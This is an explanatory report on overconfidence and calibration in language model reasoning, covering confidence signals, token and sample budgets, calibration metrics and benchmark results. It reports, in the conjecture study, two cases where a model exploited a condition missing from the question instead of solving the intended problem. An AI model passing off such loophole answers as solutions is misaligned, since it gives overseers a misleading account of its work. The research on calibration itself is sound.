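# Overconfidence in language model reasoning under a fixed compute budget

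## What it means for a language model to be confident, calibrated and on a budget

A language model is overconfident when the confidence attached to its answers is higher than the fraction that are correct. If a model puts 95% on each of a hundred answers and sixty are correct, it is overconfident by 35 percentage points. The problem matters most on questions that take many steps, such as those in mathematics and programming, where a model may write thousands of words before it answers. A user can allow a longer attempt or several attempts, but only within a limited amount of compute. Confidence is an obvious guide to using that compute well, but a poor one when the model is overconfident. Both "confidence" and "budget" have several meanings in the research, and a result about one meaning may not apply to another.

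### Tokens, chains of reasoning and runs

This section illustrates most of its definitions with one competition problem, which is to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. The answer is 97. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) gave this problem repeatedly to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and show three of its attempts. One reached 97. Another reached 353, which does not divide the number. The third was still testing small primes when it hit the length limit, and it gave no answer. Jiang and colleagues picked these three as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

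The same model can produce all three because it generates text partly at random. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. A token is roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text before repeating the process.

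A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting scores to probabilities, according to Real Python, a programming tutorial site. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. Anthropic warns that even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical outputs. Some vendors have now removed the setting. Real Python reports that Anthropic's programming interface rejects any value other than 1 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so users of those models cannot lower the temperature to reduce randomness.

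One chance error can decide whether an attempt succeeds. The successful attempt and the one that ended in 353 both start from the fact that any odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1 must leave remainder 1 when divided by 16, so the candidates are 17, 97, 113 and so on. Divided by 97, 2019 leaves remainder 79, and 79² = 6241 leaves remainder 33. Squaring twice more gives remainders of 22 and then 96, so adding 1 gives a multiple of 97. The failed attempt wrote 13 instead of 33, rejected 97 and carried on to 353.

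The steps a model writes out before answering are called a chain of reasoning, or chain of thought. In early work, researchers got models to write one by putting worked examples in the prompt, and *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) built on that method. Reasoning models write chains without examples. Many of them learned to do this through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes as training that rewards answers an automatic check finds correct. According to OpenAI's guide to its current reasoning models, a chain can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which the user pays for but does not see. In this report, a run is one chain together with the answer it leads to, if any.

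### The two budgets

A user can limit compute by capping the length of each run or the number of runs. The token budget, B, is the maximum length of one run in tokens. The sample budget, N, is the number of independent runs on the same question. Total output is at most N × B tokens. The three runs above had a limit of 4,096 tokens each, or 12,288 in total, and used 1,478 + 3,032 + 4,096 = 8,606.

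The product is therefore an upper limit. Actual spending is usually lower, and it can differ between methods with the same budget. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed each method one, two or four times the tokens of a single answer (131,072 for mathematics). They counted every call against the cap, including calls that only choose between answers. Under the same fourfold cap, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, writing three answers and choosing among them cost about 18 cents a problem, nearly twice the roughly 10 cents for writing one answer and then revising it.

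Commercial reasoning models also offer an effort setting, which typically makes chains longer or shorter but, unlike the hard cap B, doesn't fix where they stop. OpenAI warns its customers that under a hard cap, a run can use up its tokens before it produces any visible text, and the customer still pays. Studies differ in how they count these runs when measuring accuracy.

### The probability of an answer

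Suppose, for illustration, that with a cap of 4,096 tokens Qwen3-8B answers 97 on half of its runs, 353 on a fifth and some other number on a tenth, and runs out of tokens on the remaining fifth. The answer probabilities are then 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8 because the runs that hit the cap yield no answer.

Many different chains lead to 97. Some use the remainder-1 rule and some grind through small primes, and any of them can vary in wording at every line. The answer probability adds all of them up. Write x for the question, c for a chain and y for an answer:

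p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y, c | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

A model's total support for answer y is found by multiplying the chance that the model writes a given chain by the chance that it then gives y, and summing the results over every possible chain. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, point out that a single run does not reveal this total because it shows only one chain. Asking for the answer without a chain does not reveal it either, since that measures the probability of the answer without thinking, which *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) notes is a different quantity.

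A model can compute the exact probability of any one reasoning chain, but the probability of an answer y is the sum over all chains that end in y, and there are too many to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁷³⁹⁰ possible strings of 1,478 tokens, the length of the successful run. *Why Reasoning Matters?* (2025), a survey of multimodal reasoning, calls enumerating all reasoning paths intractable. The practical alternative is to run the model N times and take the share of runs that end in y. This estimate is unbiased but imprecise. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error is 16 percentage points after ten runs and 5 points after a hundred. A precise estimate therefore uses much of the compute budget.

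### Four signals called confidence

Researchers attach the word "confidence" to four different measurements.

A model's stated confidence is the probability it writes out, in figures or words, when a prompt asks for one. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to do this on arithmetic. In one example, the model answers 897 to 952 − 55 and states a confidence of 61%. Stated confidence takes little extra compute if the model gives the figure straight after its answer, and it works on any model that produces text.

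Token probability is the probability a model assigns to each token it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives its sequence probability, which Ma and colleagues use. This product becomes tiny over a long chain, even one that reaches the right answer. For a correct run of 1,478 tokens with a typical probability of 0.95 each, it is about 10⁻³³. Researchers often use an average per token instead. Lin, Hilton and Evans raise the deeper objection that these numbers measure uncertainty about wording. If a claim can be phrased in twenty ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the model is nearly certain that the claim is true. Looking only at the final answer may not help either, because a chain that has just concluded "the least factor is 353" can make 353 almost certain to come next. One way around the wording problem is to show the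 model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the token "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) call this P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

Agreement is the share of runs that give the most common answer. If seven of ten runs say 97, agreement is 0.7. It goes back to the "self-consistency" method of Wang and colleagues, who sampled many chains, discarded the reasoning and returned the majority answer. Of the four signals, agreement is closest to the answer probability, because it estimates the probability of the leading answer. It also needs the most compute, at N full runs, and it is coarse when N is small, since two runs can only give 0.5 or 1. Answers must also be easy to match, because a naive count would treat two programs that do the same job with different variable names as different answers.

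Agreement also depends on how unfinished runs are counted. In the invented example, five of ten runs might answer 97, two 353 and one something else, while the other two run out of tokens. Agreement is then 5/10 if the unfinished runs are counted and 5/8 if they are dropped. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) drop outputs that lack an answer in the required format. Their cap of 60,000 tokens a run was high enough that this rarely left a question without any usable output. A tight cap would leave more runs unfinished, so the choice would matter more.

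A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it reads or writes. The trainer records which questions the model gets right and fits a formula that predicts success from the activations. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, fit linear probes to activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Running such a probe takes less compute than generating one token. But it needs labelled training data, as well as access to the model's activations, which most commercial services do not give.

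Token probabilities, agreement and probes measure internal confidence, while the fourth signal is the confidence the model states. All four can take values between 0 and 1, but they should not be treated as readings of one underlying quantity. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that even the internal measures disagree substantially on the same chain.

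### Two questions that confidence can answer

When a model samples its answers, asking whether one answer is right is different from asking whether the model would solve the question. The two questions are equivalent for a program that always gives the same output. Kadavath and colleagues distinguished them early on as P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct, and P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. The true value of P(IK) is the share of sampled answers that are correct.

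In the running example, an ideal judge of single answers would give 97 a confidence of 1 and 353 a confidence of 0. An ideal judge of the question would give 0.5 in both cases, because half of all runs succeed in the invented figures. Both judges are right, since the first estimates whether a particular answer is correct and the second estimates how often the model answers the question correctly. Yang, Wu and colleagues checked how far the two targets diverge in practice by repeatedly sampling an Olmo model with seven billion parameters on trivia questions. Among questions where one sampled answer was wrong, the model's overall success rate ranged from 0 to 1, so one failure is weak evidence about the next attempt.

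Whether a model can solve a problem is only defined for a given token budget, B. Under a cap of 1,000 tokens, none of the three Qwen runs would have finished. At 2,000, one is correct and two are unfinished, and at 4,096, one is correct, one is wrong and one is unfinished. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the chances of being right, wrong and unfinished as three curves that change with B and always sum to one. They warn against looking only at accuracy among finished runs, since the set of finished runs changes with the cap. In the invented figures, accuracy is 50% over all runs and 62.5% over finished ones. A model that reported 62% confidence before starting would be about right when measured against finished runs, but overconfident by 12 points when measured against all runs.

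The number of runs, N, matters in the same way. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.5, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. This is pass@4, and it requires a checker that can recognise the correct answer. Without one, the user must choose among the four answers and may pick a wrong one. The question "Would the model solve this?" therefore means something different for a single run, four runs with a checker, and a majority vote.

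### Calibration, discrimination and the overconfidence gap

Weather forecasters studied calibration before language models existed. They needed a way to check the probabilities they gave for rain, and Glenn Brier's 1950 article in the *Monthly Weather Review* introduced the Brier score, which is still in use. Chuan Guo and colleagues studied the calibration of neural networks in 2017, and current work on language models follows their definition.

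Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy at every level, so 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is the tendency of right answers to receive higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. A model can have either without the other. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly. If it reports 60% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it reports 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one, it discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, since every answer given 98% confidence is wrong.

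The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy. In the 99-and-98 case it is 98.6% − 60%, or 38.6 points. Its main use is to show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, if a model reports 90% confidence on half its answers and 50% on the other half, and is right 70% of the time in each half, its gap is zero even though it is miscalibrated on every answer. This is one reason researchers use several formal metrics together.

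The property a user needs depends on the decision. Discrimination is enough for picking the best of four finished answers, because only the order of their confidence scores matters. A rule such as "stop sampling once confidence passes 90%" depends on the scores' actual values. That rule would stop after the first run every time with the model that reports 98% on its wrong answers, however large the budget.

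## How miscalibration is measured

Researchers measure miscalibration by comparing a model's confidence in many answers with how often those answers are right. They can summarise this comparison in several ways, and a model can do badly on one measure and fairly well on another. The 87 forecasts about open mathematical problems in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) show how this happens. They came from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, and there are few enough of them to check most of the arithmetic by hand.

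### Forecasts about open conjectures

On August 12, 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Khaitan and colleagues had asked for problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions, half of them obscure and half fairly well known. Before trying the problems, the model stated its probability of solving each one, from 50% to 99%. Copies from the same model family then worked on all 100 until September 1, using web search, computation and other copies as reviewers.

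The solutions were checked in Lean, a language for proofs that software can verify step by step. Lean's mathematical library lacks some of the geometry involved, so several of the proofs assume specified geometric facts. A separate comparison tested whether each Lean statement matched the conjecture as written in ordinary mathematical English.

Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 of the 100 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts, and three had no clear true-or-false reading. In the other two, the model had exploited a condition missing from the written question, so it had not solved the intended problem. The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems, or 10.3%. Its average forecast was 61.7%, equivalent to predicting about 54 solutions. The overconfidence gap is 51.3 percentage points. The exclusions make little difference, since the gap is 49.4 points with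 all 100 problems and 13 solutions included.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram shows at which confidence levels forecasts are miscalibrated, which an average gap does not. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against its mean confidence. The points fall on the diagonal when calibration is perfect and below it when the forecasts are overconfident. The table gives the figures for the conjectures.

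| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Success rate | Gap | Problems × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 20.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 10.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 9.3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 3.6 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.9 |

All five points fall far below the diagonal. The first four rise from left to right, because the model solved a larger share of the problems it rated higher. The fifth breaks the pattern, but it represents a single problem, about the exact index of a minimal hypersurface, which the model reduced to a set of inequalities it could not prove. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that a reliability diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents. In a diagram of these data,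 the one problem in the last bin would look as important as the 42 in the first.

Expected calibration error (ECE) corrects for this by weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n is the number of forecasts, n_b is the number in bin b, and conf_b and acc_b are the bin's mean confidence and accuracy. For the conjectures, the last column of the table sums to 44.6, and dividing by 87 gives 0.513.

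### Why ECE is never smaller than the gap

The ECE of 0.513 equals the overconfidence gap of 51.3 points. The gap is the same weighted sum without the absolute value signs:

gap = Σ_b (n_b / n) · (conf_b − acc_b)

The absolute value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of its terms, so |gap| ≤ ECE for any choice of bins. The two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction, as all five do here. Khaitan and colleagues note that in that case the ECE adds no independent evidence of overconfidence.

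The gap and ECE differ when overconfident and underconfident errors cancel. The model in the earlier example, which reported 90% or 50% but was right 70% of the time either way, has a gap of zero but an ECE of 0.20. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for OpenAI's o3 on a test of life-expectancy estimates, where mean confidence was within 0.1 points of the mean score but ECE was 0.029. The paper reports the gap alongside ECE because ECE does not show whether a model is over- or underconfident.

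Readers can also use the inequality to check published numbers. If a paper reports mean confidence of 90%, accuracy of 70% and an ECE of 0.15 on the same answers, either the paper contains a mistake or it used a different formula for ECE, such as one that replaces each bin's mean confidence with the bin's midpoint.

### RMS calibration error

Some benchmarks report root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error instead. It squares each bin's gap before averaging, then takes the square root:

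RMS error = √( Σ_b (n_b / n) · (conf_b − acc_b)² )

For the conjectures, the RMS error is 0.517, barely above the ECE, because the large bins all have gaps of similar size. Squaring matters more when the errors are concentrated. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are perfectly calibrated, while the other ten all have 100% confidence but only five of them are right. The ECE is then 0.05 and the RMS error is 0.16. RMS error is never below ECE when both use the same bins.

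*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert-level academic questions, reports RMS calibration error based on the confidence that models state with their answers. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) applies the same measure to 398 proof tasks in theoretical computer science. It compares the confidence stated for each proof with a verifier's decision on that proof, so it measures calibration on single attempts rather than on the chance that any of several attempts succeeds.

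A model can have a low calibration error of either kind even if its confidence scores are useless or its answers are bad. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can score exactly zero by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which would have been 10.3% for the conjectures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that also has zero calibration error because it is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence.

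### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each forecast p and its outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

A forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the model succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. The conjecture forecasts scored an average penalty of 0.351. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, since the penalty is then 0.5² whether the model succeeds or fails. Forecasting 10.3% every time would have scored 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.093, although nobody knew that success rate in advance.

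The comparison with 0.093 is slightly unfair for a second reason. The study included only problems that the model rated at 50% or more, so no failure could score below 0.25. With 78 failures among 87 problems, even a forecaster who knew every outcome could not have scored below 0.224 under that rule. The comparison with 0.25 is fair, and it shows that the model would have scored better by rating every problem at 50%, the lowest rating allowed.

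Brier designed the score so that a forecaster could not improve it by being dishonest, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Suppose the real chance of success is q and the forecaster reports p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's report does not affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the best report is the true probability. A score with this property is called strictly proper. The absolute difference |p − y| is not strictly proper. With q = 0.6, an honest report of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.48, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.40, so a forecaster would gain by exaggerating. Strict propriety also makes the Brier score a candidate for a training reward.

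The logarithmic score, −log of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. A single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes it infinite, so it is awkward for models that often state 100%.

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes it as the squared calibration error plus a second term, which other researchers call refinement. Refinement is the average of acc × (1 − acc), where acc is the accuracy at each confidence level, and it is small when confidence separates successes from failures. Computed from the five bins, the squared calibration error for the conjectures is 0.267 and the refinement is 0.083. The remaining 0.001 of the Brier score comes from grouping forecasts that differ slightly. Miscalibration therefore accounts for about three quarters of the model's score.

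Because of this mixture, the Brier score and ECE can rank models differently. In *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 200 multiple-choice questions (0.149 against 0.183) but a worse ECE (0.141 against 0.110). The Brier score also depends on the question set. A model that is right half the time and always says 50% scores 0.25, while one that is right 10% of the time and always says 10% scores 0.09, though both are perfectly calibrated and neither discriminates at all. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same cases.

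### AUROC and the ranking of problems

AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Nine successes and 78 failures make 702 pairs. We can approximate AUROC from the table by treating forecasts in the same bin as ties. Each of the three successes in the 80–89% bin ranks above the 72 failures in lower bins and ties with five, so it scores 74.5. Each of the three in the 70–79% bin scores 65, the one in the 60–69% bin scores 49, and the two in the lowest bin score 20 each. The total is 507.5 out of 702, or 0.723. Khaitan and colleagues used the exact forecasts and obtained 0.714, compared with 0.5 for chance.

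AUROC doesn't measure overconfidence, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. If we subtract 50 percentage points from all 87 forecasts, the average forecast falls from 61.7% to 11.7%, and its gap from the observed frequency shrinks from 51.3 points to 1.3. The Brier score drops from 0.351 to about 0.088, but AUROC stays at 0.714.

A ranking can still help someone decide which problems to work on. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher (23.5%) and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%), so its success rate was 3.3 times as high in the upper group. The result doesn't depend much on the cut-off. At 70%, the model solved 6 of the 26 problems in the upper group and 3 of the other 61.

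These counts are small, however, and 17 problems chosen at random would include at least four of the nine successes about 7% of the time. The AUROC is also sensitive to a few outcomes. Counting the two answers that exploited faulty questions as successes lowers it from 0.718 to 0.660 on the 92 problems that were open when the model made its forecasts.

### Limits of the conjecture study

The successes were not independent of each other. One argument solved two linked problems about magnetic fields on curved spaces and another solved three linked problems about surfaces, so five of the nine successes came from two ideas. Khaitan and colleagues therefore grouped the 92 open problems into 66 blocks of related ones and resampled whole blocks. The resulting 95% interval for AUROC, 0.407 to 0.906, includes chance. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger. A 95% interval for the success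 rate that treats the problems as independent runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, and dependence would have to widen it greatly to reach 61.7%.

The model's choice of problems matters more for interpreting the gap. Suppose a model's estimates are noisy but right on average across all the conjectures it considers. If it keeps only those it rates above 50%, it will keep many that it happened to overrate, and it will look overconfident on the resulting list. The 51-point gap therefore applies to problems the model selected as promising, and may not hold for problems a mathematician would bring to it. The study also has no data on forecasts below 50%, so it can't show whether the model recognises a hopeless problem. If it does, a list that included such problems would probably give a higher AUROC.

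Finally, Khaitan and colleagues did not fix the budget or specify how many tokens or attempts each problem received, and they acknowledge that unequal effort could have contributed to the ranking. If the copies worked longer on problems with high forecasts, they would have solved more of those problems even if the forecasts were uninformative. The 3.3-fold difference is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't establish that following the forecasts would save compute. Testing that would require giving every problem the same N and B and comparing success rates.

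### Bins and small samples

ECE and RMS error depend on how predictions are binned, and researchers bin them differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten, and Michael and colleagues added an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. *AugMix* (2019), a study of image classifiers, uses bins of varying width that each hold 100 predictions.

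Wide bins can hide calibration errors, because overconfidence in one part of a bin cancels underconfidence in another, so splitting a bin never lowers the measured ECE. Kumar and colleagues estimated an image classifier's calibration error at about 0.02 with 15 bins, then found with finer bins that it was at least twice that.

Narrow bins instead tend to make ECE too high. With few answers in each bin, accuracy differs from confidence by chance, and ECE counts deviations in either direction as error. If each answer has its own bin, a perfectly calibrated model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer gets an ECE of 0.5. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated perfectly calibrated models and found that the standard estimate was systematically above zero.

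For the conjectures, the ECE is 0.513 with one bin for everything and 0.576 with a separate bin for every problem, so any other choice of bins must give a figure between those two. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same forecasts would still have an expected ECE of about 0.08 with the five bins in the table. The model's overconfidence is too large for either effect to change the conclusion.

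Smaller calibration errors are harder to detect. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 samples only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. A difference of two or three points between two models on a few hundred questions may therefore be noise.

Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, especially when most confidence scores were near the maximum. They also proposed a rule for choosing the number of bins: keep adding them as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies this rule to language models. The Brier score doesn't require bins, but it is also noisy when the sample is small.

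### Recalibration by temperature scaling

Once an analyst has measured miscalibration, temperature scaling can often remove much of it without retraining the model. This method divides the model's scores by a temperature T, as in sampling, but uses the result only to correct the reported confidence. With T = 2, for example, 90% confidence in one of two options falls to 75%. The highest-scoring option stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

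Guo and colleagues chose T for each model by minimising the logarithmic score on held-out examples. For one 110-layer image classifier, this cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Across their image tests, temperature scaling did better overall than methods with many more parameters. One of those methods had so many parameters that it overfitted the held-out examples, raising the same classifier's ECE to 25.5%.

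Temperature scaling would not fix the conjecture forecasts. Raising the temperature moves a yes-or-no forecast towards 50% but never past it. All 87 forecasts were at or above 50%, but the success rate was 10.3%. At best, scaling would turn every forecast into 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

An older method, Platt scaling, can move a forecast across 50% because it has an intercept as well as a slope. It converts each forecast to log-odds, multiplies by a constant a, adds a constant b and converts back. With a = 1 and b of about −2.8, a forecast of 52.5% becomes 6%, one of 82.5% becomes 23%, and the predicted number of solutions falls from 54 to nine. This makes the forecasts more believable but leaves their order unchanged, so AUROC is still 0.714 and the model is no better at distinguishing the problems it can solve from those it can't.

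The value of −2.8 was fitted to the same nine successes that it corrects, so it can only be tested on new problems. It might also fail on different kinds of problems. Guo and colleagues assume that a correction is fitted to examples from the same distribution as those it is later applied to. A correction fitted to conjectures that a model chose for itself would probably make the model underconfident on homework exercises.

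## How overconfident models are on reasoning benchmarks

How overconfident language models are depends heavily on which questions researchers ask. On a broad mix of test questions, the models' stated confidence has been about nine percentage points higher than their accuracy. On very hard academic questions the gap has often exceeded 35 points, and on easy questions many models are underconfident.

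### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analyses and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their answers were right 79% of the time. The table gives the average for each set, computed from the results for individual models.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap (points) |
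|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is true | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Estimating age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 |

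A study using only SciQ and SAT-EN would have reported underconfidence, while one using only LSAT-AR and HaluEval would have reported overconfidence of about 21 points.

In HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the models rated answers they had not produced. About half the answers were deliberately false, and the prompt presented each one as the model's own earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answers an average probability of 95.7% of being correct, so it can't have detected many of the false ones. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.8%, close to the actual share of correct answers.

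The same logic puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others. Four strong models (DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) solved 95% to 97% of them, while the seven weaker models solved 29% to 45%. The strong models' average accuracy was 59 points higher, but their average confidence was only 16 points higher. As a result, the strong models were about two points underconfident and the weaker ones were 41 points overconfident.

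Michael and colleagues compared the models only on questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which cut the puzzles from 230 to 86. Incomplete replies were one reason for dropping a question, so the hardest puzzles may be missing. The team also raised o3's token limit to fit its longer responses, so the models did not all have the same token budget.

### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

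US life tables supply the correct probability. Let q_i be the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age i dies at that age. For a person who has reached age a, the probability that a guess k is within r years is

p = Σ_{i=k−r}^{k+r} [ Π_{j=a}^{i−1} (1 − q_j) ] · q_i

The product in brackets is the chance of surviving to age i, and q_i is the chance of then dying at that age. The sum covers every age that would make the guess count as correct.

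The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average. The models' guesses would be right 48% to 55% of the time, so most were close to the best possible accuracy, and the models differ mainly in their confidence. At the hardest level, where a guess had to be within one year, average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. At the easiest level, where a guess had to be within 20 years, stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points between the two levels, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

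Five of the models were marketed as reasoning models, and Michael and colleagues classed the other six as chat models. Mean ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The study also measured the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which is 0 if confidence tracks difficulty perfectly and about 1 if confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slope averaged 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and its stated confidence was roughly 80% whether the question was easy or hard.

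Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from having memorized the life tables, which are public. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge and found strong evidence of specific table values in 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. The figure was below 1% for three of the six chat models. But memory can't explain the whole difference. In the 692 responses where Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, showed no sign of using the tables, its ECE was 0.037. GPT-4o, the best chat model on such responses, had an ECE of 0.084.

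### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described in 1977. Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy as questions get harder.

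The effect can appear even in an unbiased forecaster. Suppose that half the questions on a test have a 90% chance of success, the other half have a 50% chance, and the forecaster cannot tell them apart. Its best forecast is 70% for every question, which is perfectly calibrated over the whole test but 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half.

Using the same answers to measure both difficulty and overconfidence can also create the effect. If "hard" means "the model got it wrong", accuracy on the hard questions is zero by definition, and any confidence above zero counts as overconfidence. The comparison between question sets in the first table is subject to a mild version of this problem, because the models' own accuracy is the only measure of which sets were hard.

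LifeEval avoids both problems. The life tables fix the difficulty before the model answers, and the prompt includes the margin of error, so the model has enough information to tell a hard question from an easy one. A model that gives 80% confidence for both isn't using that information. The small slopes of DeepSeek-R1 (0.053) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.092) suggest this failure is avoidable, although these are also the models most likely to have memorised the tables.

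### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest published gaps between confidence and accuracy come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written mostly by academics. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, asked each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, extracted the answer and the confidence and compared the answer with the key. If a response gave no confidence, o3-mini recorded 100%, so a model that often omitted it would look more overconfident than it was.

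The table combines some of these results with later ones from Scale AI, which runs the test's leaderboard with the Center for AI Safety. The figures for the last four models date from February 2026 and appear in the Wikipedia entry on *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Estimated mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
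| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |

Calibration error has fallen since GPT-4o, but rising accuracy would have lowered it even if models had stayed just as confident. A model that always states 93% has an error of 85 when it gets 8% of the questions right, and an error of 38 when it gets 55% right. For a model that is overconfident throughout, adding accuracy to calibration error gives a rough estimate of mean confidence. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) published the mean confidence of four OpenAI models in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, so we can check the estimate against those figures. It is 54% for o3, which averaged 55%, and it is within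 three points for the other three. All four estimates are slightly low. The plain RMS formula can't give an estimate below the true mean, so the benchmark's code evidently computes something a little different.

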